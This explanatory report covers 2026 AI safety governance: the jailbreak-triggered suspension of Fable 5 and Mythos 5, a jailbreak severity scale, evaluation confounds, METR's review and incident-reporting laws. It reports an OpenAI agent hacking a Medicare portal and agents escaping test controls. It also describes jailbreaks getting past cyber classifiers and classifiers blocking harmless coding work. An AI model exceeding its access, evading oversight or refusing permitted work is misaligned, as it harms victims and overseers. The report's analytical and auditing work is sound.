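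On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

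Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and would not give details of the threat. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models.

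The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It imposed export controls on both models, so Anthropic needed government approval before any foreign national could use them. US rules can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export even inside the United States, so the order covered a Canadian working in Chicago and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

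Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended on Tuesday without agreement. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The public had used Fable 5 for less than four days before losing access for almost three weeks.

### What the government feared and what Anthropic found

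The letter did not give specific details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials maintained in the talks that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

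Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds that officials were reportedly worried about unauthorised Chinese access. Trust was already low. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 that would get Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

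Anthropic answered that the bypass had exposed nothing special, because weaker models could match Amazon's results. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model, could write the report's one demonstration attack. Anthropic also objected that requiring every company to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and advises the Commerce Department on technology, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the flaws were either already public or planted by the researchers, and that the model had done a defender's routine work.

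The published evidence supports Anthropic's account of what the researchers obtained, but it does not fully resolve the government's concern. A method that gets past the safeguards on easy material might also work on difficult targets, where Mythos-class models are far ahead of their rivals. A test on known and planted flaws cannot rule that out. Anthropic says the method exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" but does not say whether anyone tried it on tasks that only those models can do. The company's first statement mentioned only minor flaws, and it later disclosed the demonstration attack on 30 June.

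A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic had also spent months telling the public how dangerous Mythos was. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said the company had written the legal case against itself and "called it a brand".

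The order was still a poor remedy. It took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had chosen to receive it, while attackers still had other models that could reproduce Amazon's results. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which Vassilev's proof rules out. Vassilev works at NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

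### The retrained classifier and its price

Anthropic worked with the government on a new cyber classifier to get Fable 5 back online. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the model may occasionally still give information too vague to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

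The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique. Anthropic did not give a figure for variants or say how many attempts it tested. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 tries. A success matters little if the answers are vague or available from Haiku 4.5, but it would matter a great deal for a more dangerous jailbreak.

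As a tradeoff, the classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more. Resilient Cyber reports that its writer triggered the safeguards while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks, and was switched to Opus 4.8.

Before the repair, Moussouris had argued that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the model did become worse for defenders, as she had predicted. The looser rules for Fable 5.1 now permit much of the kind of work that led to the suspension. This suggests that the July classifier did more to end the dispute than to stop attacks.

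### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious Amazon's finding was. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Assessors use the scale to score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
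|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the same technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
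| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain scores zero, the assessment ends at CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack taken from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

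The assessor can raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough to need a response, a fix is unlikely soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool can, scores high for capability gain. If the technique works only on this flaw, it scores zero for breadth, which lowers the total. The assessor could still raise the level because the flaw is critical, hard to find and affects widely deployed software.

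If the same jailbreak produces the same output today, the capability gain is zero and the assessment stops at CJS-0. A CJS rating therefore needs a date and a list of comparison tools, as does Anthropic's rule on finding flaws.

Based on Anthropic's own findings, Amazon's jailbreak would presumably also score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. Officials who thought the comparison with weaker models missed the point would have scored it higher. The scale would not have settled who should run the test, but it would at least have narrowed the argument to a testable question: what attackers could do with the jailbreak that they could not do without it.

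CNAS wants the government to assess jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would take in reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test them on other companies' models and then judge the risk. The four axes CNAS proposes for this include "depth", which distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single question from one that lasts through a long task by an AI agent. The CJS scale has no separate axis for this, although Anthropic expects the most serious cyber misuse to involve long tasks. CNAS also proposes matching the response to the risk, from a simple patch to requiring verified identity and, at the extreme, ending public access.

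### Criticism and adoption

Resilient Cyber compares the CJS scale with CVSS, which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for almost two decades. CVSS gave companies a common language, but many relied only on its scores to decide which flaws to fix first. The scores do not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. The US government has stopped using them to set deadlines for its agencies to fix flaws.

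The CJS scale has a similar gap. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers, but both would get the same rating. A provider can't know how every customer uses its model, so customers would have to adjust the rating for their own use. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most never did so with CVSS.

The newsletter's writer also objects to AI companies owning the standard by which others judge their models, and would rather develop the scale through an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation already working on a broader scoring system for AI. The writer discloses being a founding member of that project, but the objection is sound. The rule against lowering a rating offers only limited protection, since a company that wants a low rating can give low scores on the axes from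 the start. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support the CJS scale, suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert and publishing how often a company overrules the expert.

Adoption has been slow. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale, but that does not commit them to using it. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking other developers to join the work and extend it beyond cybersecurity. OpenAI used its own severity criteria when it tested Astra's safeguards, and no other developer appears to have published CJS ratings for its models.

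### Staffing and partial shut-offs

A round-the-clock team for jailbreak reports, like the one Anthropic set up after the suspension, needs just over four full-time staff to keep one person on duty 168 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping two people on duty would take at least nine. Whoever is on duty also needs the authority to contain a problem, or someone they can wake who has it.

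Round-the-clock monitoring alone would probably not have prevented the June suspension, because Amazon had already told Anthropic about the problem. Anthropic also knew by Friday evening that other models could find the same flaws, and told officials so. But it had neither a test that officials trusted nor a temporary measure they would accept during the dispute.

In principle, Anthropic could have shut Fable 5 off only partially, using fallback to send all security work, or even all coding, to Opus 4.8 and leaving Fable 5 available for everything else. Nobody knows whether officials would have agreed to this, but the source who spoke to Axios said officials had wanted Anthropic to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic would have had to act before the letter arrived, because the export controls covered every use of the model by a foreigner.

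Complying with the letter through a partial shut-off would have been much harder. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. An identity check doesn't necessarily solve this either, since a US driving licence does not show citizenship, and a provider often doesn't know who a business customer's end users are. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish nationality. Collecting that information from everyone in case of another such order would be very intrusive.

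### When a model disappears

Customers lost Fable 5 less than five hours after Anthropic received the letter. A business that depends on one model needs a second model that it has already tested on its own work, and a setting that lets it switch without rewriting its software. It cannot assume that automatic fallback will work when a model is no longer available. Agents should also save their progress regularly so that another model can continue an unfinished task.

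In June, Opus 4.8 was an obvious substitute because the order didn't cover it. An order or outage that affected a whole company would require a model from another provider, and the best one might not be available. Around the time Fable 5 returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 organisations approved by the White House, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe.

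A backup model also needs its own contract, data-retention terms and, for security work, trusted access. A penetration-testing firm that applied for Anthropic's Red Team Access only after losing its usual model could be without a replacement for most of an outage as long as June's, even if Anthropic met its two-week target.

Access returned in stages, so customers also need to know which company's service they depend on. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first, while customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it there. Most subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July and then had to pay with usage credits. Businesses had reason to repeat their tests before switching back, because the new classifier could interrupt coding work that had run without trouble in June.

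## Outside checks and legal duties

Most outsiders can check a model only by using the public product, as customers did when they retested Fable 5 after its return. Those customers could see the response to each prompt, but not how a classifier had scored it, how many other customers the classifier had blocked, or how much misuse offline monitoring had missed. Evaluators invited by a company can see some of this information. Regulators and courts can demand it, usually after something has gone wrong.

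### Independent tests of Fable 5

Fable 5's safeguards complicated evaluations of the model in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Evaluators using the API could count a refusal as a failure or retry the prompt on Opus 4.8.

That choice barely affected Fable 5's overall score but made a large difference on science questions. Vals AI, a benchmarking firm, scored the model both ways. On its overall index, Fable 5 got 75.14% with Opus 4.8's answers included and 74.92% with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Fable 5's higher GPQA score therefore included Opus 4.8's correct answers to about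 38% of the questions.

The higher figure applies to customers who have switched on fallback and the lower one to customers who have not, but neither measures Fable 5 alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions, and the score was 53% with Opus 4.8 answering those instead. Opus 4.8 could have got none, some or all of them right, so Fable 5's own correct answers made up between 44% and 53% of the test. If Fable 5 had answered every question, it could have scored between 44% and 62%. The plausible range is much narrower, but the uncertainty still matters because Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by only about seven points.

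Anthropic's retention rule, which was meant to help the company check its users, also made outside evaluation harder because it led some evaluators, including the ARC Prize Foundation, to withhold their private questions. Anthropic later allowed zero retention for internal business applications, but that exception may not cover a public benchmark.

Giving evaluators a copy of the model without safeguards would solve only part of this, because they would be scoring a model that the public cannot use. A score measured with the safeguards on can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier. Evaluators need to publish both scores, with the date and the share of tasks that fell back.

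### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An invited evaluator can find things that prompting a model would not reveal. Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

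METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

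The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.

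According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's work, but METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check METR's reasoning.

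Redactions mattered less in an earlier pilot, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to study risks from AI agents used inside the companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR stated that it knew of no important redacted information beyond what it noted in the text. Outside review may also lead to changes in what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, then issued an updated review in which it anticipated changes to the report's public version.

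METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, although it used free tokens. It still needed an invitation, which gave it some reason to avoid upsetting the company. The published criticism suggests that METR was willing to criticize Anthropic anyway, but the public cannot measure how much this incentive affected the assessment.

### What the law requires

Anthropic gave METR access without a legal order. The law requires less detail and sets its strictest deadlines only for severe harm. This table lists the main duties as of early December 2026.

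| Law | Who it covers | What they must publish or keep | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A transparency report with each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework; originals of redacted documents for five years | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
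| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Frameworks and transparency reports like California's | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" | Technical documentation for regulators; a public summary of training content | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code of practice |
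| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Developers that choose to take part | Nothing | None |

SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the file that contains the trained model) that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The third is loss of control of a model, resulting in death or injury. The fourth is a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

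Most of the misuse providers handle falls far below those levels. Providers need not report a phishing operation, a stolen API key or a universal jailbreak unless it leads to one of these outcomes. SB 53 also does not require them to keep users' prompts, publish their classifiers' error rates or count their bans, so Anthropic published its ban figures voluntarily.

An incident report under SB 53 goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services and can be very short. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, it must give the date of the incident, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in "a short and plain statement" and disclose whether it involved internal use of a model. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, and companies may redact trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). State officials can share the reports with legislators, the governor and the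 federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, 2025). The office will start publishing summaries in 2027, so nobody outside government can yet say how many incidents companies have reported.

New York's deadline is much shorter, but its law is not yet in force. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to match California's law more closely. A new oversight office within the state's financial regulator will take reports from developers and the public, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Polk, another law firm, says the office can accept federal rules in place of New York's reporting standard. IRMI explains that only the state can enforce the act, because it gives private citizens no right to sue.

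Either state's rules could still change. In June 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws, Pillsbury reported.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of such models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models, and record and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office can ask for documents and run its own evaluations. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the act's separate rules for high-risk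 AI systems, but not these duties.

"Without undue delay" is open to interpretation, so the code of practice sets deadlines. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

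Thresholds based on training compute are easy to check, but they don't measure what a model can do. As training methods improve, a developer can build a dangerous model while staying below the threshold. A revenue threshold has a similar weakness, because a small company could release a model as capable as a large company's.

The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, imposes no duties on developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create mandatory licensing or approval. However, the government has powers outside this voluntary framework that developers also need to account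 for. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used separate powers to issue an export-control order that took Fable 5 offline.

### The Medicare breach and when the clock starts

All these deadlines depend on somebody noticing the incident. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into the government's Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

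OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI did not write to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September, 29 days later. It told the agency that the model had read parts of program files and created a small test file, and that there was no sign the model had reached patient records.

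OpenAI's email went to an address for security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

If the deadlines had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August under California's 15-day limit and by 15 August under New York's 72-hour limit. But the breach injured nobody, so California's law, SB 53, probably did not cover it. A deadline that starts at discovery also would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, and it may even give companies a reason to look less carefully. A duty to review agents' logs within a fixed time would address that delay. The government also needs a staffed contact point, because a report sent within a 72-hour deadline could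 still sit unread for half that time.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Regulators have so far relied mainly on older consumer law. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, it then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

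California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight of its tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

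The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The other incidents may have been minor, but the state complains that OpenAI would not provide enough detail to tell. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

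OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the break-in, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The fines alone are unlikely to worry OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. California is also asking the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, either of which could cost far more.

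Four advocacy groups had filed a similar suit four days earlier against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) lists other incidents, including a false report to Philadelphia police that press accounts attribute to an Anthropic model. If either case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can ask the court to order the companies to hand over internal records, and evidence presented at trial is usually public. This process gives outsiders stronger access than any evaluator has, but it can take years.

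Deception claims also create more legal risk for a company that describes its safeguards in detail than for one that publishes nothing, because lawyers have more statements to test. Compulsory reports such as those under SB 53 reduce the advantage of publishing nothing, because failing to report also breaks the law.

### Three ways to check a provider

Self-reporting, invited or contracted review, and state inspection have different weaknesses.

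| | Self-reporting | Invited or contracted review | State inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The company chooses what to measure and how to describe it | Reviewers reach their own conclusions but need the company's permission, and sometimes its money | Officials do not need the company's goodwill but may have political aims |
| Access | Complete, if the company looks | Whatever the agreement allows | Whatever the law lets officials demand, though a company can resist or answer narrowly |
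| Confidentiality | The company decides what to publish | The company can redact, and good terms let reviewers disclose that it did | Officials can see secret material but often cannot publish it |

Self-reporting can still produce uncomfortable information. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological threats, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders would have had great difficulty finding it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much the company had voluntarily revealed, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of any self-report have to presume.

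Government inspectors could test a developer's readiness, but secrecy limits what everyone else learns. The NSA's test for covered models is classified, and California's incident reports are closed to the public. Officials also need technical staff who can recognise an incomplete answer. The dispute over Fable 5 showed that things can go badly wrong when a government and a company have no test they both trust.

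A combination would work better than any of the three alone. Reviewers with METR's level of access could examine the evidence, publish their conclusions and list what the company made them remove, while a regulator received the unredacted version. California already has part of this, since developers must keep the unredacted originals of their published documents for five years. Someone other than the company would need to choose and pay the reviewers.

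### Testing a claimed detection rate

Suppose a provider claims that its monitoring catches 90% of malicious sessions. An auditor first needs to know which kinds of misuse, products and classifier versions the claim covers. She also needs to know how quickly the provider must detect a malicious session for it to count as caught, because detection after 54 days may do little to help the victim.

The obvious test is to read a sample of traffic and count what the provider missed. In an invented example, the provider handles 10 million sessions and flags 1,000, of which 90 prove malicious. The auditor reads 1,000 of the 10,000 unflagged sessions that scored highest and finds two malicious ones, which suggests about 20 in that group. She then reads 3,000 of the remaining 9,989,000 and finds none. Her best estimate of the detection rate is:

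90 / (90 + 20) = 82%

That estimate is almost useless, because finding none in 3,000 sessions is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to one in 1,000. That would mean nearly 10,000 missed sessions, so the real detection rate could be below 1%. Reading enough sessions to rule this out would be slow and would seriously invade innocent users' privacy.

Planting known cases works much better. The auditor could run 400 harmless imitations of misuse campaigns through ordinary accounts and see how many the provider caught. If it caught 340, the detection rate would be 85%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to reject the 90% claim for campaigns of that kind. The monitoring staff must not know which accounts are the auditor's. The accounts should also differ in age, payment method and access route. Some should go through cloud companies or have zero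 data retention, because the provider may see less of what happens on them.

Planted cases reveal little about attackers whose methods the auditor has not thought of, so people who did not build the classifiers should design the cases. The auditor also needs the false-alarm rate at the same settings, because a monitor could catch every attacker by flagging every user.

Test results also have to be adjusted for traffic that the monitor never examines:

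overall detection rate = share of traffic monitored × detection rate on that traffic

A classifier that catches 95% of misuse in the traffic it scans, but scans only 80% of traffic, catches 76% of misuse overall if misuse is spread evenly. An auditor needs a record of when each classifier was running, and on which products, to spot an outage like Anthropic's eleven-month gap. She should be able to check those logs against hashes held by someone outside the company.

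Finally, she needs written permission, because even imitation attacks could break the provider's usage policy. She also needs the right to publish a bad result. SB 53 would not help her much if the provider objected. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects some of a developer's employees from retaliation but not outside evaluators, so a provider could refuse her access to its next model after an unwelcome finding.
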